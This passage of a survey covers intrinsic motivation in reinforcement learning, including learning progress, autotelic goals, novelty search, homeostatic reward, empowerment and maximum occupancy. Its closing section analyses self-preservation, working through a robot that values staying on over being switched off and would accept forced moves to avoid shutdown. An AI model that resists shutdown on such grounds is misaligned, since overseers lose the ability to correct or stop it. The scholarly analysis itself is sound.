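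The paper also argues that maximising reward destroys interpretability. In Knox's example, the policy that crashes one time in ten was worth 4. At 10 points for a success, a policy that succeeds four times in ten, stands idle the rest of the time and never crashes is also worth 4, so nobody can tell from the total which policy the agent has. Ringstrom's planner instead computes two separate probabilities, that a policy will reach its goal and that it will violate a constraint. A person can read both, and the planner can chain one policy's outcome to the start of the next. For the office robot, somebody would still have to define which event counts as having charged and which as having fallen down the stairs. The planner therefore removes the reward but still needs a test, written before the robot moves, of whether it has done what was wanted.

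## Agents that choose goals by curiosity and learning progress

Unlike Ringstrom's planner, the office robot's drive to master whatever it can do needs no goals from the designer. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) tried such a drive on a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog.

### The Playground Experiment

The robot dog was on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and another that swung when hit. It could not walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch to bite. For each action it chose up to five numbers, such as the angle of the head and the strength of the bash. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw a toy, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. Random actions usually changed nothing, because a bite had to be aimed at a toy and the dog could detect a swinging toy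 only if it was looking that way. It was not programmed with either fact.

Before each action, the program predicts what the sensors will read afterwards, and then it records the error. It starts by treating all its experience as one region. When a region contains more than a set number of examples, the program splits it in two, choosing the cut that leaves the outcomes within each part most alike. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors. Learning progress is the fall in a region's average error:

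LP = ē(earlier) − ē(now)

Each average covers about 25 errors, and the earlier one ends 15 examples before the later one. The program looks up the region that each of a range of possible actions belongs to, then takes the action whose region has shown the most progress. About a third of the time it acts at random instead, so that it keeps collecting new data from neglected regions.

Suppose the office robot has four activities, with prediction errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

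| Activity | Earlier error | Error now | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling down a clear corridor | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Docking at the charger | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Watching a screen of static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for raw prediction error goes to the screen and stays there, because the static on it never becomes predictable. A robot rewarded for learning progress practises docking until its docking error is down to 0.05 and barely falling, then switches to pushing chairs, which now offers more progress. It has no reason to seek out the corridor, which it has mastered, or the static, which it can't learn.

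The regions are essential to this. A robot that compared its latest errors with the ones just before, regardless of activity, would record a drop of 0.88 when it turned from the static to the corridor, more than three times its progress at docking. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that such a robot would keep switching activities instead of getting better at any of them.

Some noise remains after averaging. If single errors at the screen vary by about 0.2 around their mean, the difference between the two averages varies by about 0.04. The static will sometimes appear to offer half as much learning progress as the chairs. A progress-driven robot is therefore most likely to overlook skills that improve slowly.

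In the run that the 2007 paper describes in detail, the dog began by acting at random and then spent a while only moving its head. Next it bit in all directions, then bashed without looking anywhere in particular. It went back to looking, this time around one of the toys, as the toy came in and out of view. Then it bit the right toy repeatedly, and finally it bashed the other one while looking at it.

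Because each real run took most of a day, the researchers built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. In every run, the dog went through a period of regularly biting one toy, and in 78 per cent of runs it also went through a period of regularly bashing the other. The full sequence, in which the dog looked first and aimed its actions badly before it aimed them well, appeared in 34 per cent of runs. A few runs went quite differently, and Oudeyer and colleagues compare these with infants who crawl before they can sit.

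The usual order follows the complexity of the actions. Turning the head takes two numbers, biting three and bashing four. The designers chose how many numbers each action takes, so they partly determined the order without meaning to. They also chose three sensors that register little except seeing, biting and swinging. Nobody told the dog to bite the toy, but there were few other predictable effects to discover on that mat.

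A simpler simulation tested whether seeking learning progress helps a robot learn. A wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that responded to the pitch of the robot's sounds. In one range of pitches the toy moved at random, in another it jumped to the robot, and in a third it stopped, so its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. The robot concentrated on the jumps first, then on the stationary toy, and mostly avoided the random movement. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the stationary case about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. But the random robot was ahead for roughly the first 3,000 actions, while the curious one was still concentrating on the jumps, which were easier to predict.

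Pursuing learning progress can also lead to skills that nobody planned. Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *From hardware and software to kernels and envelopes*, describe a four-legged robot that chose the rhythm of its motors and predicted how its camera image would change. For about half an hour, it mostly wobbled on the spot. Then a movement happened to shift it, usually backwards, and it began to explore movements of that kind. After about three hours, it could typically turn and walk forwards, backwards and sideways. A robot rewarded for approaching an object might never have learned to walk backwards.

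Oudeyer and colleagues interpret the dog's development in Piaget's terms, but a biting schema appears only in the dog's behaviour. Their program has no data structure for it, whereas Drescher's would. The drive is still a reward in the sense of the previous section, and they write it as a return to maximise, though in practice their program looks only one step ahead. The designer fixed the measure of progress, the actions and the sensors, and the dog formed the regions and determined the order in which it practised. Its predictions could be wrong, but it had no task to fail, even if it never bit anything.

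### Goals that come with their own tests

The dog on the mat was never trying to bring about a particular state. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, distinguish drives like the dog's, which concern prediction, from drives that reward an agent for achieving goals it has set itself. Agents of the second kind are autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Each goal has two parts:

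g = (z, R_z)

Here z is a compact description of the goal, and R_z is a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. If z is a position, a common test is

R_z(s) = 1 if D(φ(s), z) < ε, and otherwise 0

The function φ picks out the relevant features of the state s, such as the robot's coordinates. D is a distance and ε is the tolerance. If z is the spot beside the printer and ε is ten centimetres, the robot succeeds when it stops within ten centimetres of that spot.

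The agent observes its state, samples a goal, acts, and scores the attempt with its own test. It learns a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, z), which takes the state s and the goal z as inputs and outputs an action a. The agent can then use one network for many goals, and practice at reaching a printer also helps it reach a window.

Having the test inside the agent also makes it easy to use hindsight relabelling, in which the agent replaces the old goal with the place it reached, recomputes the reward and learns from the attempt as a success. Suppose the robot sets out for the printer at (5, 2) and ends up at (3, 4). Its test returns 0, so the attempt provides little information about how to reach the printer, but the same movements are a good example of how to reach (3, 4). Colas and colleagues credit this technique with dramatically reducing the experience such agents need. The agent must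 be able to score an attempt against any goal, which it can't do with an external reward for a single task.

The agent also has to choose which goals to practise. One method favours goals of intermediate difficulty, but a robot might reach a goal half the time because it is still learning, or because the goal is to enter an office that somebody else locks at random. Learning progress, now measured as improvement in reaching goals, can distinguish the two cases. Some agents use the absolute value of learning progress, so they also favour goals they are getting worse at. If the office robot docked less reliably as its charging contacts wore down, it would have a reason to practise docking again, provided that it tried often enough to detect the decline.

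One of the surveyed methods combines progress with the success rate:

v = (1 − success rate) × progress

If docking succeeds 90 per cent of the time and its learning progress is 0.10, its value is 0.01. If chair-pushing succeeds 20 per cent of the time and its learning progress is 0.08, its value is 0.064. The robot would choose chair-pushing even though docking is improving faster.

### Who chooses the space of goals

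An autotelic agent could learn how to describe goals, which descriptions are valid, how to choose among goals and how to test for success. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic even if it only chooses among goals, and in most of the work they review, engineers supply the rest. The goals are typically positions for the robot or some blocks, and the test measures ordinary distance from those positions. The agent decides which test to apply, without anyone in particular wanting the outcome, but the designer still fixes the form of every test before the agent acts.

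Whether an agent counts as autotelic can depend on where an observer draws its boundary. Agent57, a game-playing program, selects a balance between curiosity and game score at the start of each episode. Its developers did not describe this as choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues argue that Agent57 is autotelic if the selection mechanism is counted as part of the agent. This is a fair use of their definition, but the program is the same either way, so readers can infer little about an agent's independence from the label alone.

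*Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (Manoury, Nguyen and Buche, 2019) describes a system that learns affordances by setting its own goals. A simulated wheeled robot is placed in a room with nine cylinders, of which the green ones move when pushed and the red ones don't. The robot sets itself goals, such as moving an object by a certain amount, in areas where its competence has been improving. It uses the results to build models of what it can do and a classifier that predicts from an object's properties whether a given affordance applies. It can also use one skill as a step in another, such as driving to a cylinder in order to push it. The designers gave it the list of objects and each one's position, shape, radius, height and colour, but not the category "pushable". These properties limit the goals it can express, so it could aim to move a cylinder half a metre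 to the left but not to make less noise.

Other agents learn their goal space from experience. A common method trains a generative model on images the agent has seen, then uses new images from the model as goals. The designer no longer has to list which features matter. But the agent can only propose goals similar to what it has already seen, which Colas and colleagues consider a serious limit on discovery. Their IMAGINE system overcomes this limit by recombining phrases from goals described in language, such as "grow any blue object", into new goals. People supplied the language for IMAGINE, while in some later systems a language model proposes the tasks.

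A learned space also makes it harder to tell whether the agent is wrong about reaching its goal. Anyone with a tape measure can check whether a robot has reached a pair of coordinates. But if the goal is an image and a learned model computes the distance to it, the model may treat two scenes as the same although they differ in something important. A robot aiming for an image of itself on the charger could stop a centimetre short and count this as success. Some agents learn the distance itself, for instance by estimating how many steps separate two states. This distance is closer to what the robot can do, but the agent still judges its success by its own estimate.

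Researchers therefore go back to using their own tests after training. Colas and colleagues suggest giving the agent goals it has never practised, counting interactions the experimenter finds interesting, or measuring how quickly the agent learns a task it did not set itself. They accept that these are proxies, and think people will eventually have to interact with such agents to judge what they are good at.

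### Search without an objective

Giving up an objective can sometimes be the quickest way to reach it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated wheeled robots in mazes. The robots' controllers evolved through mutation and selection. In one condition, selection favoured robots that finished closest to a goal point. In the other, called novelty search, selection ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished. The novelty of an end point x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours among present and past end points:

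ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

In a maze of medium difficulty, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while selecting robots for closeness to the goal needed 56,334. In a harder maze, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting for closeness succeeded in 3 runs and random selection in 4, so selecting for closeness did no better than chance.

The harder maze has dead ends near the goal, and the real route first leads away from it. A robot that starts along this route scores worse than one stuck in a dead end, so selection removes it. Novelty search keeps it because few earlier robots ended up where it does. A better objective, such as distance along the corridors, would avoid this problem, but its designer would need to know the route.

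The result depends on the maze being closed. A robot can finish in only a limited number of places, so a search for new ones eventually covers them all, including the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could achieve novelty by wandering into empty space, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. Defining novelty as a new end position also helped. If it had meant a new pattern of wheel speeds, the robots could have produced endless novelty by varying how they spun on the spot. Lehman and Stanley used a success criterion to recognise a solution but not to guide the search.

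### Comparing artificial drives with animals

Researchers can also judge a drive by comparing an agent's behavior with that of animals, which explore without being given a task. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, compared simulated fish with recordings of larval zebrafish. A zebrafish swims to hold its position when it sees its surroundings drift past. If experimenters fix its head and stop the scene from responding to its swimming, the fish struggles, gives up for a while and then tries again.

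Keller and colleagues trained simulated fish with each of four existing drives, which reward surprise, novelty, disagreement among several predictors, and learning progress. Under all four, the fish eventually settled into constant swimming or constant rest. The researchers' explanation is that the reward for any repeated strategy fades as the fish learns, so no stable rhythm develops.

Their own drive, 3M-Progress, uses two predictors. The fish learns the first in ordinary water, where swimming works, and the program then freezes it. The second learns in the new situation. If ε is the mismatch between their predictions and ε̄ is its running average, the reward is

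r = |ε̄ − ε|

While the fish struggles, the mismatch is high, but the average soon catches up and the reward fades. Resting lowers the mismatch, which creates a new gap and a new reward until the average falls too. Switching between the two stays rewarding because the frozen predictor never changes. Fish with this drive alternated between effort and rest. Their networks accounted for nearly all the variance that any model could explain in the recorded activity of neurons and astrocytes, a type of supporting cell.

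The match is impressive, but the behaviour did not arise without reward. While the first predictor was learning, the simulated fish received a reward designed to make it swim back to its place and then rest. The main experiment also penalised effort, and the researchers chose a symmetrical reward function to encourage periodic switching. The simulated fish had therefore experienced both activity and rest under a designer's reward before its own drive took over. The comparison also covers only one kind of behaviour, which the real fish perform in almost the same way.

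In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of 20 drives in the same simulated fruit fly. Every tenth of a second, the fly chose one of seven movements: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. After training the fly for 50 million decisions, the researchers placed it on a virtual ball in darkness to match an experiment on nine real flies. With nine of the 20 drives, the simulated fly had a session in which it never turned or turned in only one direction, which real flies don't do.

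The best match came from a method called DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need". At the start of an episode, the program draws a number z, which stands for a skill. A separate network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from what the agent senses. In its simplest form, the reward is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the right skill and p is the probability of drawing it. With ten equally likely skills, a guess at chance earns 0 and a certain, correct guess earns log 10, about 2.3. A further term rewards varied actions within each skill. The agent learns ten recognisably different ways to behave, and the discriminator serves as the test for each. Neither the designer nor the agent specifies what a skill is for.

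In real flies, activity in one brain region partly predicts the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead. Kutscher and colleagues checked whether the agents' internal activity did the same. They also checked how well earlier movement alone could predict the turn. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from earlier movement |
|---|---|---|
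| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up, a curiosity method | 65.4% | 66.3% |

DIAYN is much more predictable than a fly on both measures, but the ratio between the measures is about 1.10 for both DIAYN and the fly. For Never Give Up, the ratio is just under 1, so its internal activity adds nothing to what can be predicted from its movement. A learning-progress drive made turns predictable from movement (72.4 per cent) but did not match the flies' internal signal.

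DIAYN's nine test sessions, each with a different skill, had a wide range of left and right preferences, much like the nine flies. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly keeps to one way of exploring, while the population covers many. But they compare nine skills of a single trained agent with nine separate animals, which could differ because of their genes or early development without any fly having a drive towards diversity. The designers also supplied the seven movements, so the drives only determined when the simulated fly used each one.

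### How drives to learn go wrong

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, analyses how such objectives fail. Agents driven by prediction error or novelty can end up staring at noise, which Belikov considers fairly easy to fix. The agent can train a network to infer which action led from one state to the next, and then measure novelty only in the features this network uses. Those features exclude noise because it doesn't help identify the action.

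What Belikov calls "camping on a toy" is harder to prevent. An agent rewarded for information about the present state of the world can collect reward indefinitely by rolling a fair die. Each roll has six equally likely outcomes, so seeing the result provides ln 6, or about 1.79, nats of information. The thousandth roll earns the agent as much reward as the first, even though it has long since learned all it can about the die. Rewarding learning progress avoids this particular trap, because the agent's predictions about a fair die stop improving.

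An agent rewarded for diverse skills can earn the full reward without exploring far. Suppose a DIAYN agent starts at the centre of a disc and can observe its position. It can divide the disc into ten slices and take one small step into the slice assigned to its current skill. If the discriminator is already certain, going further earns nothing more. A robot arm could similarly learn ten ways of waving. An added reward for novelty would push the agent outwards, but this can fail if the program rescales the novelty scores within each batch of episodes. Distances of 10, 20 and 30 metres then receive the same scores as 10, 20 and 30 centimetres, so the agent can explore less and less without losing reward.

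Belikov notes that an agent can find a limited set of behaviours that satisfy a fixed objective and cycle among them indefinitely. This may happen even to an agent that combines several drives. Avoiding it probably requires a growing supply of new challenges, such as competitors that also learn. But such cycling, like the spinning of Georgeon's agent, is a failure only to someone who wanted the agent to explore. Belikov's proposed tests, which measure time spent on toys and area covered, use the experimenter's criteria rather than the agent's.

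Belikov's main proposed remedy is to make energy scarce. Every action would use some, and an agent running low would move weakly and erratically. An agent that values empowerment, meaning control over what happens next, would then have a reason to find food without any reward for eating. Belikov has not yet run the experiments. The effect would also depend on the agent's drive. An office robot rewarded for raw prediction error would have a reason not to charge if a low battery made its wheels erratic, because their movement would be as unpredictable as the static.

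## Agents that aim to keep themselves going

Belikov's scarce energy would give an agent a reason to find food, but only because low energy would make it worse at pursuing some other drive. Enactivists instead hold that an organism pursues everything else in order to keep itself going, and that only something that could cease to exist can fail by its own standards. If they are right, the office robot must be able to cease to exist before it can have goals of its own.

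### What a living thing can get wrong

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, first explain why a heart that pumps too slowly is doing badly by looking at the body as it is now. The lungs, liver and veins need the heart to pump at a certain rate if they are to last, and the heart needs them in turn, so the standard comes from what the rest of the body needs. A car has no such standard, because its parts don't produce and maintain one another. Many philosophers instead explain the standard by history, because natural selection kept hearts for their pumping.

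They extend this reasoning to behaviour, where a network of habits and skills maintains itself. A single habit can persist by reinforcing itself, but Barandiaran and Rama compare a lone habit to a parasite. An agent has an identity to maintain only when many habits depend on one another, so that one habit can damage the whole network.

They describe a goal as a temporary attractor within this network. An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from a range of starting points, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. A goal can't simply be wherever an agent ends up, because then the agent could never fail and every organism's final goal would be death. So they imagine the ball on an elastic blanket, which it deforms as it rolls. While a goal lasts, it pulls behaviour back on course after a disturbance. Once the agent reaches the goal, that dip in the blanket flattens and another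 forms elsewhere.

One example is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The guest looks for ginger ale in the fridge, the pantry, a shop and finally a café, then starts looking for the glass instead. The drink serves a further goal, feeling at ease in company. The highest goal in the hierarchy, maintaining the guest's whole way of behaving, serves no further goal.

On this account, behaviour is goal-directed only if the goal shapes it from the start, the agent compensates for disturbances or switches methods, and success or failure affects what the agent does next. An office robot that misses its charger, logs the failure and halts doesn't qualify. But a reinforcement learner and an autotelic agent that practises docking both change their behaviour after failing, so these behavioural tests alone wouldn't exclude them. Barandiaran and Rama exclude artefacts because a designer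 or user assigns their goals, so their argument for doing so depends on the claim about self-maintenance.

Barandiaran and Rama apply the account to a mistake that Piaget discovered. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides it at B while the infant watches, but after a few seconds' delay the infant reaches for A. More trials at A make the error more likely, and infants who stand up for the B trial do much better than those who stay seated. Barandiaran and Rama locate the error in a conflict between the infant's own activities, since it looks towards B while reaching out of habit for A, so no outside standard is needed to recognise that something has gone wrong.

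An observer does need to know what the infant was after, though. The reach failed if the goal was to get the toy, but succeeded if the goal was to repeat the habit of reaching to A. Barandiaran and Rama accept that both goals are present, and add that the infant may also be trying to please the adult. Their best evidence that the toy matters is that infants look at the adult more after a wrong search and, as some experimenters report, sometimes go on to search at B. Few studies have recorded this second search, because experimenters usually restart the trial after the first.

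### Equilibration as a dynamical process

Di Paolo and colleagues give Piaget's closed cycle of activity a more exact form. They treat agent and environment as two coupled systems, each of which changes the other. Take someone bouncing a ball. One stage of the cycle is pushing the ball down, and the next is meeting it on its return. The person assimilates the ball if two conditions hold:

- *Stability.* During each stage, the hand's movements and the ball's responses keep each other within their usual range.
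- *Transition.* Each stage leads reliably to the next, so the cycle closes.

Piaget's two kinds of disturbance then become failures of these conditions. A much heavier ball is an obstacle, because the usual push no longer produces the usual bounce. A sloping floor is a lacuna, because the push works as before but the ball comes back somewhere else.

Accommodation lets the cycle close again by changing the parameters that govern the agent's behaviour, such as the strengths of neural connections. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that real accommodation always includes some randomness. If the agent already had a sure way of dealing with the slope, it had assimilated slopes all along and only seemed to struggle.

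They find support in Ivo Kohler's experiments of the 1950s, in which people wore goggles that inverted what they saw. Deliberate strategies for correcting fast reaching movements did not last, but repeated, essentially random attempts eventually corrected them. The recovery was also piecemeal, so a wearer might see a car in the right place with the letters on its number plate still reversed. Each activity seems to have closed its own cycle.

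Di Paolo and colleagues think an agent that learns without limit needs some standard of its own, such as whether the cycle closes, because a designer's utility function covers only the situations its designer considered. But their mathematics takes the division into stages as given, so somebody still has to decide where pushing ends and waiting begins. A closed cycle also need not be a good one, since an agent that spins on the spot closes its cycle very reliably.

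*Extended Skill Learning* describes learning in the approach of Gibson's followers as attunement, whereas enactivists think the animal constructs what it learns to do. An affordance can therefore show that an agent is wrong about the world, while a broken cycle shows only that something in the relation between agent and world has stopped working.

### Machines that restore their own balance

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine on a similar principle in 1948. His homeostat consisted of four connected electrical units, each with a magnet that swung as currents from the others reached it. If a magnet swung too far, a switch gave its unit a new setting at random, and this continued until all four units settled. Each switch had 25 positions, giving 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations. Ashby called this kind of adaptation ultrastability. Di Paolo and colleagues regard it as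 perhaps the first mechanistic account of open-ended learning, but they object that purely random search is inefficient and doesn't build on what the system has already learned.

In 2000, Ezequiel Di Paolo used Ashby's idea in a simulated robot with two light sensors, two wheels and a small neural network. When a neuron's activity left a middle range, the connections to it began to change. Di Paolo evolved the networks both to approach lights and to keep their neurons within range. He then swapped the left and right sensors, which no robot had experienced during evolution. The robot turned away from lights at first. This pushed its neurons out of range, its connections changed, and in time it approached lights again.

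The recovery is impressive because the robot received no signal that it was going the wrong way. But its neurons had no inherent need for light, and could in principle have stayed within range while the robot sat still. Losing the light pushed them out of range because Di Paolo had selected robots that were good at both approaching light and keeping their neurons within range. A success criterion had therefore linked the two before the robot's lifetime began.

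Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, dispensed with any such target. Their model works like a path across grass, where each walker wears the path down and so makes the next walker more likely to take it. The controller keeps a record made of nodes:

N = ⟨p, v, w⟩

Here p is a combined state of the sensors and motors, v is the direction and speed at which that state was changing, and w is a weight that helps set the node's influence. When the simulated robot comes near a familiar state, the controller moves the motors much as it did before. The more often and recently the robot has done something, the more likely it is to do it again. Under certain conditions, stable patterns formed that depended on the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings together.

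This model has no reward and no task, and in that respect it meets the requirements of the enactive argument. A habit is precarious because it fades unless the robot keeps repeating it, as *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* also emphasises. But repetition sustains the habit, not the robot. If the office robot once circled a pillar, each lap would make the next more likely until its battery ran out, and nothing in the habit would register the falling charge. Such a habit is the parasite in Barandiaran and Rama's comparison.

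### Reward as distance recovered

Homeostatic reinforcement learning makes the body's needs explicit and computes the reward from them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, represent an animal's inner condition as a point H, with one coordinate for each regulated variable, such as temperature or blood sugar. The ideal condition is the set point H*. The animal's drive is its distance from there:

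D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers m and n control how much large deviations count, and with both equal to 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. If n is larger than m and both exceed 1, a given meal is worth more to a hungrier animal. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it brings:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Suppose the office robot has set points of 80 per cent charge and a motor temperature of 40 °C, and is now at 40 per cent and 70 °C. Its deviations are 40 and 30, so its drive is √(40² + 30²) = 50. It has time both to charge, which adds 40 percentage points, and to roll down a cool corridor, which lowers the temperature by 30 degrees and uses 5 points of charge.

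| Order | Drive before, between and after | Rewards | Plain total | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, then cool down | 50, 30, 5 | 20, 25 | 45 | 42.5 |
| Cool down, then charge | 50, 45, 5 | 5, 40 | 45 | 41 |

Without discounting, the two orders tie, because each total is just the first drive minus the last. With discounting, the robot prefers the order that removes more of the deviation sooner. Keramati and Gutkin prove this in general. In separate time steps, their result amounts to

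Σ γᵗrₜ = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) × [D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + …]

The robot can't change D(H₀), so maximising the reward is the same as minimising the discounted deviations in the brackets. When γ is 1, those deviations get no weight, and the robot could let its battery run dangerously low as long as it recharged later.

This reward gives the robot nothing to gain by docking repeatedly, unlike a reward for sensing the charging current. The robot loses as much reward when its battery runs down as it later regains by recharging, and the loss comes first.

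The reward also explains how animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received the same cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The temperature drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day they received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response to the cue, because correcting early kept the later deviation from normal small.

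Some eating and drinking doesn't fit this scheme. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that animals drink saccharin solution, which has no food value, and keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs. They think liking alone drives some behaviour. They still favour set points as a way to resolve what they call the reward paradox, which is that animals don't receive scores from their environment and so have to work out for themselves what a taste or an embrace is worth.

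### Empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy

Three other proposals replace the list of bodily needs with a more general measure. The oldest of them is empowerment, which Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, defines as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations:

𝓔 = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much information an action A gives about a later observation O. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. When each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can move to any of four neighbouring squares has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of those moves leave it where it was, so it has three outcomes and about 1.6 bits. With a flat battery, its empowerment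 is zero. A screen of static produces many different observations but adds nothing to empowerment, because the robot's actions don't affect them.

In active inference, an agent acts so as to bring about observations it prefers. A distribution P(o) gives high probability to those observations, and the agent favours plans with low expected free energy:

G = −E[log P(o)] − expected information gain

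The first term is large when a plan leads to unwelcome observations. The second favors plans that would help the agent learn about the hidden state of the world. Such an agent therefore has a built-in form of curiosity alongside its preferences.

Maximum occupancy drops the preferences. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, describe an agent that seeks the greatest variety of future paths:

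V = E Σ γᵗ [entropy of the action + α × entropy of the next state]

When options are equally likely, their entropy is the logarithm of their number. An agent with only one available action has an action entropy of zero, which gives it a reason to look after itself. Suppose the robot has power for ten steps, γ is 0.9 and α is 0. In the open it has four options at each step, worth ln 4, or about 1.39. Suppose also that the charger is five steps down a corridor where the robot can only go straight, and that one charge lasts indefinitely. Wandering until the battery dies is worth about 9.0. Wandering for five steps at the mouth of the corridor and then going to charge is worth about 10.5. The robot therefore wanders until the last possible moment and then goes to the charger, although the formula has no term for charging.

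Moreno-Bote and colleagues compare maximising occupancy with maximising an ordinary reward, using a simulated four-legged "ant". An ant rewarded for moving right ended up only running to the right, while one that maximised occupancy walked, turned, rotated and jumped. In both cases, the simulation ended if the ant's torso touched the ground.

The proposals are closely related mathematically. A negative α in the occupancy formula favours predictable results and so approximates empowerment. A large α, with a reward for being near a target distribution of states, gives a version of the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference. Moreno-Bote and Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz compared the three in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (2023), using a grid world and a cart that balances a pole. The empowerment agents were drawn to unstable balance points,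 where a small push can lead to very different results. They and the free-energy agents kept to a few states and actions, while the occupancy agents made exploratory movements that looked like dancing. Kiefer replies that these agents could see the full state of their worlds, so the part of active inference that deals with uncertainty had no role.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues also propose a test for intrinsic reward, although Singh and colleagues had said no computational feature could provide one. They count a reward as intrinsic if it depends on the agent's own policy. Action entropy is intrinsic by this test, since the same move brings less reward as the agent becomes more likely to make it. Valence and homeostatic rewards count as extrinsic because they don't depend on the policy. The distinction is mathematically clear, but it doesn't separate the agent's standards from the designer's,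 because a designer chose the entropy formula too.

### The dark room and the source of the set points

An agent that seeks only its preferred observations can simply find a dark room stocked with food and water and stay there. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a room with everything the body needs because hunger would soon drive the agent out of an empty one. Few animals live like this. Rats, for example, prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food.

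One reply is that the information-gain term gives the robot a reason to explore. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to observing a healthy battery and 0.1 to observing a low one, and is indifferent to what else it observes. Staying beside the charger in a dark cupboard guarantees a healthy battery, so G is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Going to see whether the lift works carries a 20 per cent chance of a low battery, which raises the first term to 0.54. But if the robot assigns equal probability to the lift working and being broken, the trip has an expected information gain of ln 2, or 0.69. Subtracting this gives a G of −0.15, which is lower than the value for staying, so the robot leaves the cupboard.

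Once the agent knows about the lift, the trip is back at 0.54 and the agent chooses the cupboard. The reply works only while there is something left to find out. A designer could add variety to the preferred observations, but would then be conceding that the original preferences were not enough. Maximum occupancy does not have the dark-room problem, but it has a different one. Moreno-Bote and colleagues imagine a casino with a roulette wheel that offers a huge number of bets, where an agent that maximizes occupancy would play forever.

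The more serious objection is that a set point is a success criterion. "Charge at 80 per cent" is a test that somebody fixed before the robot moved, and in the example above somebody also decided that one degree matters as much as one point of charge. Kiefer concedes that preferred observations work in practice much like a hand-set reward function, but adds that an agent can also draw its preferences from the same model it uses for prediction. It then has to be explained where that model came from. Juechems and Summerfield treat the set points for hunger and thirst as innate, but admit they don't know how a person acquires the goal of becoming a lawyer. They can't explain it by reward, because in their theory reward is progress towards a goal.

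An enactivist would answer that a living body's set points aren't arbitrary. An animal that gets too cold dies, and its preference for warmth ends with it. The robot's set point of 80 is arbitrary, because the designer could change it to 20 and the robot would run just as well for a while. Only an empty battery stops the robot, and someone can then recharge it. By this standard, homeostatic reinforcement learning models an organism's needs without giving the robot any. This fits Rafiee and Sutton's conclusion that nobody has yet built an agent whose standards arise from its own organisation.

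### When self-preservation comes first

The theories described here make self-preservation the agent's basic goal, whereas AI safety researchers usually expect it as a by-product of other goals. A robot rewarded for running errands, for example, has a reason to stay on because it can't run any once somebody switches it off, but its designer can at least try to remove that reason by changing the reward. Moreno-Bote and colleagues instead define the overall objective as unique and immutable, with food and water only as means to it, and Kiefer borrows Schopenhauer's phrase "will to live" for the basic motive. In Barandiaran and Rama's hierarchy, an errand could only be a means to the agent's upkeep. They write about organisms and not about off switches, but to comply with a shutdown request, such an agent would have to give up the goal that all its other goals serve.

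Under maximum occupancy, if a robot has four free options per step and γ is 0.9, staying on has a value of ln 4/(1 − 0.9), or about 13.9, and being off has a value of zero. The robot would even accept a long stretch of forced moves to avoid being switched off, if it would have some freedom afterward. That choice would be correct under the robot's own objective, so a person who called it a malfunction would be judging it by a different standard.

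Whether an agent tries to keep itself going depends on how its designer represents being off. Moreno-Bote and colleagues treat death and an empty battery as states with only one available action. Kiefer objects that a real death increases disorder, so an agent that maximised entropy should find it attractive. The agent avoids death only because its designer has already drawn a boundary between it and its surroundings. Under homeostatic reward, a robot that starts at its set points has D(H₀) = 0, and the equation for total reward shows that no future can then be worth more than zero. If being switched off ends the sum of rewards, this robot loses nothing by it, although one with a low battery might still resist so that it can recharge first.

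A designer could define "off" as a comfortable state for the robot, but only because the robot's needs are entries in a program. An agent like those enactivists describe would depend on its own activity to exist, so its designer could not redefine what it stood to lose.

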